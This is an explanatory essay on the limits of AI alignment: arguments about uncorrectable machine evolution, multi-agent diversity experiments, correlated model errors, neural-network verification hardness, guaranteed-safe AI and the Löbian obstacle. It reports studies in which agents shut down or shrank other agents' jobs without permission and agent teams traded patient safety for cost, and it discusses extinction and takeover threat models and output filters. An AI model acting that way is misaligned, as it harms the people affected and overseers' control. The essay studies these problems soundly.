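Feedback can control a system only under certain conditions. A thermostat works because someone has chosen a target temperature, the sensor measures the right thing, the heater is powerful enough, and a few cold minutes do no lasting harm. To steer an AGI with feedback, people would have to know what behaviour they wanted, recognise departures from it, and correct them before the damage became permanent, and the AGI would have to allow the corrections.

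### Can machines correct for their own physical needs?

The systems theorist Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has written several explanations of Landry's work, argue that feedback is bound to fail in the long run. They call their argument substrate-needs convergence, because it starts from what machines physically need. It applies to AI that has become fully self-sufficient, and it runs roughly as follows:

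1. A self-sufficient AGI has to replace its own worn-out parts, so it has to run mines, chemical plants and chip factories.
2. Its parts change over time, because it keeps learning new code and cannot copy hardware perfectly.
3. Some of the changed parts happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last longer or multiply. These parts become more common, as in biological evolution, even if nothing in the system aims at this.
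4. Machines and their factories do well in conditions that are deadly to people, such as extreme temperatures, little oxygen and toxic chemicals. Over time, the surroundings change to suit the machines.
5. The AGI cannot correct this drift. It can only control effects that it can measure and model, whereas evolution acts on all of its effects.

Landry puts the time to extinction at less than 500 years. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, states that it is impossible in principle to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life. If so, the only way to be safe from AGI would be never to build it.

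Step 5 is the most disputed. One commenter on *What if alignment is not enough*, a post that summarises the theory, finds the argument plausible but suspects that any proof of it relies on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. For the drift to matter sooner, the commenter writes, the theory seems to require "an incompetent superintelligence" that devotes too little of its computing power to finding and correcting such effects.

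Another critic points out that people sometimes resist strong material incentives for a very long time. For example, most Hindus in India do not eat beef, although the country has plenty of cattle. Ellen replies that a few thousand years is short by evolutionary standards, and that people and cows need almost the same environment. He adds that restraint among machines would have to be nearly universal, since even a small group without it could keep growing. The last reply is serious, but it assumes that the other machines could not stop the group.

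Step 5 also seems to assume that safety requires more control than it does. A thermostat measures only the temperature of a room, yet it can keep the room warm. An AGI that monitored the oxygen in the atmosphere could react to a dangerous fall without knowing which of its billions of parts had caused it. But it could still miss an unforeseen danger that it wasn't monitoring.

Evolution also needs changes that pass from one copy to the next, and computers can prevent many of these. A computer can calculate a short number called a checksum from a piece of code, compare it with the checksum of each copy, and discard copies that don't match. This catches accidental errors but not changes that the AGI makes on purpose as it learns, which raise the separate problem of self-modification. The pressure Landry and Ellen describe could be real, but they have not shown that it would overcome every possible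 correction.

Even a successful proof would not show a weakness specific to algorithms, because the supposed limit applies to any controller. A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control*, another post about the theory, asks whether an AI ecosystem's control of itself is any different from humanity's control of itself, since human society also never stops learning. In terms of the four premises, the exemption claim fails. The commenter adds that more powerful intelligence brings both greater risks and a greater ability to deal with them, and is very uncertain how the two balance out.

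Dolgikh (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of intelligence. According to *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, a short summary of the paper, a generally intelligent system must be able to explore, adapt and develop goals on its own, and these abilities "may inherently lead" it away from human norms. The summary then calls the divergence "a logical consequence" of them, which is a much stronger claim. A system that can develop new goals might develop bad ones, but the ability alone does not determine which goals it will have.

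### An experiment with ten debates

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept misalignment as a fact and look for a way to live with it. They propose an "ecosystem" of AI agents with different goals and ways of reasoning, which they call agentic neurodivergence. No agent would be in charge, and if one became harmful, the others would counteract it.

To study how such agents affect one another, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, debate ten ethical topics, including euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of the Earth. They ran the debates once with mainly proprietary models, which companies keep to themselves, and once with open models, which anyone can download. The models took turns commenting, and each debate ended after 50 comments, after 45 minutes, or when the models began to repeat themselves. The debates produced 1,029 comments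 in total.

Each group included "red agents", whose job was to provoke the others and challenge human-centred values. A human expert in AI ethics played this role in the group of proprietary models, and two AI models played it in the group of open models. One of these two proposed extreme measures, such as letting AI govern to protect nature.

The researchers measured how much the comments varied and how often the models seemed to change their opinions. They grouped comments with similar meanings into clusters and found more than 12 clusters among the open models, compared with at most 5 among the proprietary ones. They also gave each comment a stability score, based 40% on its meaning, 30% on the complexity of its text and 30% on its emotional tone, and counted a drop below a threshold as a change of opinion. Such drops were common in the open models but rare in the proprietary ones.

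This score is a rough guide to opinions, because a model that repeats its view in more complicated and less cheerful language would score as less stable. The researchers also calculated the threshold from each topic's own scores, as the median minus half the interquartile range, kept between 0.3 and 0.7. If the scores are spread symmetrically, this equals the lower quartile, so about a quarter of the comments in any debate would fall below the threshold however steady the speakers were, unless the 0.3 or 0.7 limit applied.

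The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because the open models faced two AI provocateurs and the proprietary models faced one human. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say this probably explains some of the difference between the two groups. They also count LLaMA as proprietary, although its maker, Meta, lets people download it.

No number of 50-comment debates could confirm or refute the theorem, which is about all possible agents over unlimited time. The debates do not directly test the remedy either, since no agent had the chance to do harm or to stop another from doing it.

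*Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), a press release from King's College London, the university of senior author Hector Zenil, says the commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions but would also be harder to correct if they were already off course. However, the red agents were meant to push models away from human-centred values, not back towards them. Being easy to influence may make an agent easier to correct, but it also makes the agent easier to corrupt. For example, two of the open models, qwen and dolphin-phi, often agreed with the red agents.

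### Do different agents fail independently?

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' mathematical case for diversity is that the probability of all the agents becoming harmful falls exponentially as their number grows, provided that the agents are independent and have unrelated objectives. If five such agents each have a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all five do is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

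If the agents share a flaw, this calculation no longer holds. Suppose there is a 2% chance that something in their common training data makes all of them harmful. Then the chance that they all fail is at least 2%, however many agents there are.

The calculation also assumes that one good agent is enough to prevent a disaster. If a single harmful agent can cause one, adding agents increases the risk. With five independent agents, the chance that at least one becomes harmful is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty, it is about 88%.

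Today's language models do not make mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports highly correlated errors in all three of its datasets. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

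Choosing models for their diversity may help a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares the most diverse groups of models with other groups of similar ability. Models in the diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The evidence for diversity is better in tasks where agents get in each other's way by all doing the same thing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete. Groups running Google's Gemini completed 7.25 jobs on average when each agent received a different number in its prompt, compared with 5.5 when all nine received the same number. The agents made nearly the same choices overall in both conditions, but the different numbers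 spread those choices more evenly across the groups. With another model, Haiku, the numbers made no difference.

These studies measure exam answers and completed jobs, not harmful behaviour, but they give a reason to doubt that agents with similar training would fail independently. Giving the agents different objectives might make their failures less correlated, but not necessarily independent.

### Do agents keep one another in check?

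Even if some agents stay safe, they have to notice what the others are doing wrong and act on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

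The teams tended to choose savings. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, it was about 35 points lower. A second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, at 3 points.

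Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker in the news task. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements.

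The agents in these teams shared a goal, whereas those in the proposed ecosystem would not. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different person but had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four environments, these agents got worse results for the group than a single coordinator that worked for everyone.

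In the computing-budget environment, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Many agents never did anything, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% when teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. Agents running GPT or Qwen models often shut down or shrank other agents' jobs without permission. The agents in this environment could stop one another, but they used this ability to compete for resources.

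Paliskara and colleagues fixed some of these problems. In the clinic, teams running Opus 5 found an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the displaced patient in 70.5% of cases. Giving every agent stricter booking instructions raised this to 95.3%, better than the coordinator's 84.3%. In the computing-budget environment, adding a team leader helped at every team size.

Neither study tested teams that mixed different models or ethical principles, so neither shows that diversity is useless. But both suggest that agents do not automatically restrain one another, and most of the successful fixes relied on shared rules or giving one agent more authority. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues want to avoid a central controller because, they argue, it would be one more agent that nobody can control.

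Their remedy relies on cooperation among the agents "most aligned with human interests", so people must also identify those agents. People might gather enough evidence to do this for the particular agents they use, but they could then use the same evidence to decide which agents to build and release in the first place.

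## The cost of proof for finite systems, and designing for proof

The strongest evidence that a particular AI is aligned would be a mathematical proof. The undecidability theorems do not strictly apply to real machines, because a real computer has finite memory and an algorithm could eventually work through everything the computer can do. But this may take longer than the universe has existed. Some critics therefore base their argument on the time required instead of undecidability. They argue that a proof of alignment may be possible in principle but would take too long to find.

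### Checking every input

Suppose a neural network always receives an input of L bits, and a judge function can tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. A tester can then run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and judge every output. Melo and colleagues call alignment in this case "decidable, though intractable".

With 20 bits, the test takes about a million runs. With 100 bits, which hold only about twelve characters of ordinary text, it takes 2¹⁰⁰ runs, or about 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion runs a second would need about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

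Language models accept far longer inputs. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a sound verifier that only observes a model's outputs may, in the worst case, need a number of tests proportional to the number of possible inputs. This is because even the last untested input could trigger bad behaviour.

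But a single argument can often cover a huge number of inputs, so nobody needs to try them one by one. A program that doubles a whole number always outputs an even number, and anyone who reads the program can see this without running it. Formal verification depends on finding arguments like this.

### Why neural networks can be hard to verify

Many neural-network verifiers calculate with ranges instead of single inputs. Suppose that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and that a network first calculates their sum and their difference. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the network then adds the two results, a simple verifier calculates a range of −4 to 4 for the total. But the total is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The verifier's range is too wide because the method doesn't account for both results depending on the same inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with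 Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses this example to explain why such ranges become looser as networks get deeper.

This kind of verifier is sound because the true outputs always lie within the range it computes, but it is not complete because that range may include forbidden values that the network never produces. Complete verifiers deal with this by splitting the inputs into smaller regions and repeating the calculation for each. They often split on a ReLU, a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Each split can double the number of cases, so 100 splits could produce 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

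If the widely believed conjecture P ≠ NP is true, no cleverer method can avoid this problem for every network. The argument uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. No known algorithm solves all such puzzles in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's length, and P ≠ NP implies that none exists.

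*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) gives a recipe that turns any 3-SAT formula into a small network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the network has two kinds of parts:

- For each variable, two ReLUs calculate how far the input is from ½. This distance reaches its maximum, ½, only if the input is exactly 0 or 1.
- For each clause, one ReLU calculates a penalty. For "A or B or not C", the penalty is ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.

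The network adds up the distances and subtracts the penalties. With n variables, the output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The puzzle therefore has no solution if and only if the network never outputs n/2, so a verifier that was fast for every network would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The construction in an earlier paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), needs only 2n + m ReLUs in a single layer for a formula with m clauses.

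Computer scientists call problems at least this hard NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, so it shows that some networks are hard to verify but not that most are. People have no quick method for 3-SAT either, so the difficulty is not peculiar to machines.

Trained networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to a picture. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds to determine whether any such change to a given picture would alter the classification. It ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, or 5%. On the hardest network, it ran out of time on 14%.

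### Sound, complete and fast

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier of alignment can be simultaneously sound, complete and tractable (finishing in polynomial time). A verifier can have any two of these properties. For example, a verifier that approves every system is complete and tractable but not sound.

Agarwal's case is that verifying networks is NP-hard and that a limited number of tests reveals little. Agarwal grants that NP-hardness, not undecidability, is the relevant limit for today's language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision.

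Agarwal illustrates it with a classifier that has a single adjustable number, θ (theta). The classifier takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, which means θ is at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned, and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06. A sound verifier that tests no input in that gap gets identical results from both, so it has to reject both.

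More tests narrow the gap without closing it. A verifier's n test inputs divide the range into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. Suppose the boundary between aligned and misaligned lies in the middle of that interval. All classifiers with θ inside the interval give the same test results, so a sound verifier has to reject them all, including the aligned half, which is at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. For example, with nine tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a boundary at 0.05, the verifier has to reject every aligned classifier, because they all output 1 on every test, and so does the misaligned one with θ = 0.06.

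The proof relies on a verifier that can only try inputs and observe outputs, but by Agarwal's definition, a verifier receives the system itself. A verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05, and is then sound, complete and fast for every classifier in the example.

Even a verifier that only runs tests can judge almost every classifier correctly if it knows the boundary. It can test x = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned. The only aligned classifier it rejects is the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal's bound assumes the boundary falls wherever the tests have left the widest gap, but testers usually know what standard a system has to meet.

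Reading a large network is much harder than reading θ. Someone who has all the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, must still work out their combined effect. This can take a great deal of computation because the problem is NP-hard, which is the first barrier again. Agarwal claims that the barrier from limited testing is independent and would remain even if P = NP. But if P = NP, a verifier that reads the weights could quickly determine whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output, so limited testing would not be a barrier for it.

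The limit on testing applies to people who cannot read the weights, such as outside evaluators who can only send prompts to a company's model. Agarwal's argument is a reason for them to ask for more access.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of 32 hidden units, whose output was supposed to stay at or above 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. A verifier that used simple ranges certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the region, but failed at 64% and above. This shows only that one incomplete method failed on one network, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. The network was also wrong at 5% of the grid points Agarwal used to measure its accuracy. If any of its errors lay inside the square, no sound verifier should have certified the whole region.

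### One system or all systems

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, offers five mathematical arguments that safe and highly capable AI is out of reach. One is that deciding whether a system is safe on every input is coNP-complete, about as hard as showing that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution. Yao anticipates the objection that the hard cases may be rare and replies that a capable but misaligned AI would seek out the unusual situations in which its safeguards fail.

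This reply confuses worst-case inputs with worst-case systems. A misaligned AI might look for the worst inputs, but a proof of safety already covers every input. The hardness theorem is about the systems that are hardest to verify, and developers can avoid those, just as they can avoid the programs in the undecidability proofs.

Yao also argues that tolerating a few errors would not help, because a very capable AI would need an error rate of at most one in a billion. But the hardness proof covers only tolerances below the smallest error rate a faulty system can have. For a system with 100-bit inputs, all equally likely, that smallest rate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. One in a billion is far above this, so the proof doesn't cover it.

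In that case, random testing works well. Three billion random tests without a failure would give about 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. The computer that needed 40 trillion years to try every input would finish these tests in three seconds. But the result holds only if the inputs in real use resemble the random ones. Yao's point applies here, because an AI or a hostile user searching for rare failures would not choose inputs at random.

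Yao also argues that robustly safe networks have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so training will almost never find one. Yao's own simulation counts against this, because 186 of its 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, and random sampling would almost certainly never hit a set with zero volume. A network whose output stays well below a limit on every input in a bounded range is also a simple counterexample. Its output stays below the limit after any small enough change to the weights, so the safe networks around it fill some volume.

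Gumbau Mezquita challenges the idea that undecidability doesn't apply to finite machines. He uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a record of a computer's memory at each step of a run. The proof uses a logical statement to describe a Turing machine's run from start to halt. Some finite record fits this description if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether such a record exists would solve the halting problem.

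Gumbau Mezquita concludes that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty from one finite system to the whole range of them. He argues that an AGI needs a guarantee for the whole range because it may turn itself into a different system. If a system doesn't change, however, engineers need a proof about only that system. The theorem also allows particular proofs that cover infinitely many finite cases, such as a proof that a sorting program works on lists of every length.

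Even one finite system can be too large to search. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. But many questions about a chess program can be answered without solving chess. For example, a programmer can guarantee that the program never makes an illegal move by having it check each move against the rules before playing it.

### Filters, proven parts and time limits

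Melo and colleagues propose a similar check for AI. The system runs the judge function on each output after the model produces it, so it doesn't have to judge 2ᴸ outputs in advance. If the judge function rejects an output, the system replaces it with one known to be acceptable, such as a refusal. As long as the model always halts, the whole system is provably aligned with the judge function, whatever the model outputs.

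The filter requires extra computing and causes some unhelpful refusals. People also still have to write a judge function that captures what they value. In practice, developers often use classifiers trained to recognise harmful text, and these can make mistakes. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives formal guarantees for such classifiers, but only for their final stage, which converts the network's internal representation of a text into a verdict. These guarantees don't show that the rest of the network represents every harmful text correctly.

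More broadly, Melo and colleagues propose building AI from proven parts. Engineers start with a few components that have a desired property and a few ways of combining them that preserve it, so every system they build this way has the property too. Halting is one such property. Each layer of a standard network finishes after a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers does as well.

Safety is often harder to preserve. Suppose one routine in the hotel's robot butler gives callers a guest's room number so that they can send flowers. Another opens the door for anyone who gives a room number and claims to have lost the key. Each routine might seem acceptable alone, but together they let a burglar into any guest's room. Engineers would have to prove that both the individual routines and their combination are safe.

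An AI agent runs a model in a loop, acting on each output before generating the next. Even if every run of the model halts, the agent may run forever, and a filter that judges each output separately may miss harm that builds up over many steps. Melo and colleagues therefore want every AI system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. A simple counter can enforce this limit.

They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the AI's reward that grows until it outweighs anything the AI could gain by continuing. They compare an AI without such a penalty to the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water until it causes a flood. The counter is more dependable, because the penalty works only if the AI actually pursues the reward its designers wrote down, and ensuring that it does is the inner alignment problem again.

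A time limit makes alignment decidable, but checking for it may still take a lot of computation, and an AI can do harm before it stops. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a manageable limit. At a billion checks a second each, 2⁸⁰ checks would take one computer about 38 million years, or a million computers about 38 years.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The effect of an output often depends on circumstances that a simple filter can't take into account. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore propose to combine three components:

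- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

The verifier can check a plan without analysing the network that produced it, so the approach can work even if nobody understands the network. This avoids much of the difficulty of verifying neural networks, but it requires a good model of everything relevant that the plan might affect.

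Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For systems that deal with people or whole economies, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI will have to help write them. For instance, a language model could write a simulation as a readable program, which human experts would then audit.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, both co-authors of that paper, had made a more ambitious proposal in 2023. They argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI, and proposed building them from components with proven safety properties, on hardware that complies with provable contracts. The most demanding version would also require a proof that the world model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

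### What researchers had verified by late 2026

Nobody has come close to verifying the alignment of a large language model. The networks in the 2026 verification competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and the verifiers had to determine whether changing some or all of a picture's pixels could make the classifier mislabel it. The networks in the benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The designers had cut the number of layers to make verification feasible.

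The verifiers also produce errors. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is not on the list, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning they had AI write the code.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) explains that existing guarantees for large language models mostly concern software wrapped around the model, average behaviour over some range of prompts, or rules that a monitor enforces while the model runs. None of these covers the worst that the model itself could do.

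Progress with ordinary software has been much faster, because AI can now write the proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the theorems in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that run several tasks at once. The model could try each theorem up to thirty times, with a proof checker reporting its errors. It proved all 4,257, along with 217 theorems about the standard libraries of the programming language Rust. It also proved all 318 theorems in another collection, of which earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

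Checking such proofs doesn't require trusting the AI, because a small, reliable program examines every step. But the theorems in this experiment came from existing libraries, so people had already decided what to prove.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system. Its kernel, the core that controls the hardware, has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The researchers planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They verified xv6 with only bug fixes and a few small changes, although it was not designed for verification.

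The theorem even covers unverified programs. An unknown program running in the system's sandbox, a restricted environment, may print anything, but it cannot corrupt the kernel. Engineers could use similar proofs to confine an AI's code without first understanding the AI. They would still have to worry about what the AI printed, since people might act on it.

These results weaken the argument that proof takes too much work for the software around an AI, but they do much less to weaken it for the network inside. The agents could break the xv6 proof into pieces because the kernel consists of functions with identifiable purposes, whereas a network's weights have no labels explaining what they do.

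### Estimates that fall short of proof

Some researchers look for arguments that are weaker than proofs but more informative than test results alone. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, studies heuristic explanations, which estimate a network's behaviour from its structure. Researchers start by assuming that quantities are independent, then revise the estimate when they find a connection between them.

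Mathematicians reason this way about Goldbach's conjecture. Near 4 × 10¹⁸, where the computer checks ended, about one number in 43 is prime. If primes occurred at random with that frequency, an even number of that size would be the sum of two primes in about 10¹⁵ ways. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were none. This gives the guests of the hotel with the Goldbach robot a reason for confidence beyond the numbers already checked, though it isn't a proof, because primes don't occur at random.

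The same kind of reasoning could give much tighter estimates for neural networks. Suppose a network adds 100 quantities, each between −1 and 1. A verifier that ignores how they are related must allow for any total from −100 to 100. If the quantities vary independently and are spread evenly over their range, the total will almost always lie between −20 and 20. But a hidden connection could make them all large at once, and a network that behaves badly only in response to a rare trigger would contain such a connection.

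*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related criticism, that existing methods for estimating how often language models do rare and unwanted things have no guarantee of accuracy. It develops guaranteed limits on that probability. This is a more modest goal than proving that the behaviour never occurs, but it may be more realistic for large models.

### What a proof leaves out

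A proof about an AI shows only that it meets the specification people wrote, assuming their model of the world is accurate. Even the xv6 theorem has gaps in both its specification and its model. It implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted messages. But it doesn't require the system to print anything, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled this out by running the system. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another. And it assumes that the hardware behaves as the official model of the processor describes, but the researchers found a bug in that model.

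Neural-network verifiers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Many of them assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results. Near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, rounding can make a network produce an output that the proof ruled out.

The gaps are much larger when an AI acts among people. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells. Small errors in a world model can also add up. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof based on it guarantees safety over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, that guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after a million steps.

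Critics conclude that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, for example by allowing for every plausible way a person might react. They add that an AI capable of taking over would need to predict the world reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI's own model might be as opaque as the rest of the AI, and people need one they can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accuracy and readability may conflict, especially in models of human behaviour.

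Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can criticise them and watch for signs that they have failed. Defining harm is a different kind of task. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, someone has to define "harmful" precisely enough for a verifier to use, including in cases where people disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

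## Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof that a program is safe applies only to that program. If the hotel's robot butler rewrites its own code overnight, yesterday's proof may not apply to the new version. People could prove the new version safe too, but if the robot changes often, or in ways that people struggle to follow, it may have to do much of the checking itself. Alignment theorists have therefore studied how a system could establish that its successor is safe, which a theorem from 1955 makes difficult.

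### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's incompleteness theorems to apply. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement P, T proves "if P is provable in T, then P" only if T proves P.

The statement "if P is provable in T, then P" means that any proof of P in T is reliable. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for statements P that it proves anyway. For example, a consistent T cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1", because it would then also prove 0 = 1.

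The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if P is provable in T, then P". Adding "P is false" to T's axioms gives a system T′, which can prove that T has no proof of P. T has a proof of P exactly when T′ is inconsistent, because a proof by contradiction derives a contradiction from the assumption that P is false. So T′ proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. T′ is therefore inconsistent, so T proves P.

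### A robot that considers building a copy of itself

Suppose the butler, A, reasons in T and acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. The hotel is busy, and A considers building an exact copy, B, for the night shift. By its own rule, A must first prove that everything B does will be safe. It might try this argument:

1. B takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. (A can establish this by reading B's code.)
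2. So if B locks the guests in their rooms, T proves that locking them in is safe.
3. So if B locks the guests in, locking them in is safe.

The third step assumes that if T proves the action safe, it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about locking the guests in only if it already proves that locking them in is safe, which we hope it does not. A therefore cannot use this argument to approve B, even though B follows the same rule as A. A could look for a separate safety proof for each action B might take, but then it would have to work out B's decisions in advance.

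This difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, doesn't make B dangerous. It arises only when the case for B's safety depends on B's reasoning. If B had a simple filter that blocked every command to lock a guest's door, A could prove from the code that B would never lock anyone in.

### Weaker successors

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₁ be a formal system T plus the axiom "any action that T proves safe is safe", let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve one that reasons in T₉, and so on down the sequence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that each agent in such a sequence can prove less than the one before.

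The loss may be smaller than it sounds. Engineers could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and allow a million generations, each losing only one axiom about trust. But the sequence still ends, and no robot in it can approve a successor whose theory is as strong as its own.

Some constructions avoid the decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. But endless trust can cause procrastination. Suppose the butler eventually has to repair the fire alarm but has no deadline. If each version can prove that the next will make sure the alarm gets repaired, each can leave the job to the next, and nobody ever does it. According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest fixes for the obstacle lead to inconsistency,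 and weaker ones can lead to this endless procrastination.

Another option is to change the agent's logic so that Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The theorem applies to beliefs as well as proofs if an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs and follows three rules: it believes what follows from its beliefs, it believes that it has the beliefs it has, and it believes everything its logic proves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for such agents, and presents two that stay consistent. Any logic that avoids the theorem has to restrict one of these rules or the sentences an agent can form, so the agent loses some inferences that seem reasonable.

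### Proofs of limited length

Real robots cannot search for proofs forever, so suppose B accepts only proofs of up to k characters. For a fixed k, A can get around the obstacle by checking every text of up to k characters and finding all the safety proofs that B could use. A then has those proofs and knows that B will take only actions that they prove safe. But with 50 symbols and a limit of 100 characters, A would have to check about 10¹⁷⁰ texts.

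A bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Andrew Critch published in 2019, limits the shortcuts. Roughly, if one argument establishes for every large k that "if P has a proof of at most k characters, then P", P must already have such a proof when k is large enough. (P may itself mention k.)

The same theorem can also help programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to two copies of a program that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof of limited length that the other will. If a short proof that both cooperate exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes the proved statement true. This if-then claim is what the bounded version of the theorem requires, so for large enough limits the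 proof exists and both copies cooperate.

This works because finding the proof makes the statement true. A proof that locking the guests in is safe would not make it safe, so the method does not help A approve B.

### Trust without proof

A could also settle for confidence instead of proof. This may give up less than it seems, because an agent that proves things about the world still has to assume how likely different worlds are. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that the agent's proofs about the world are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations.

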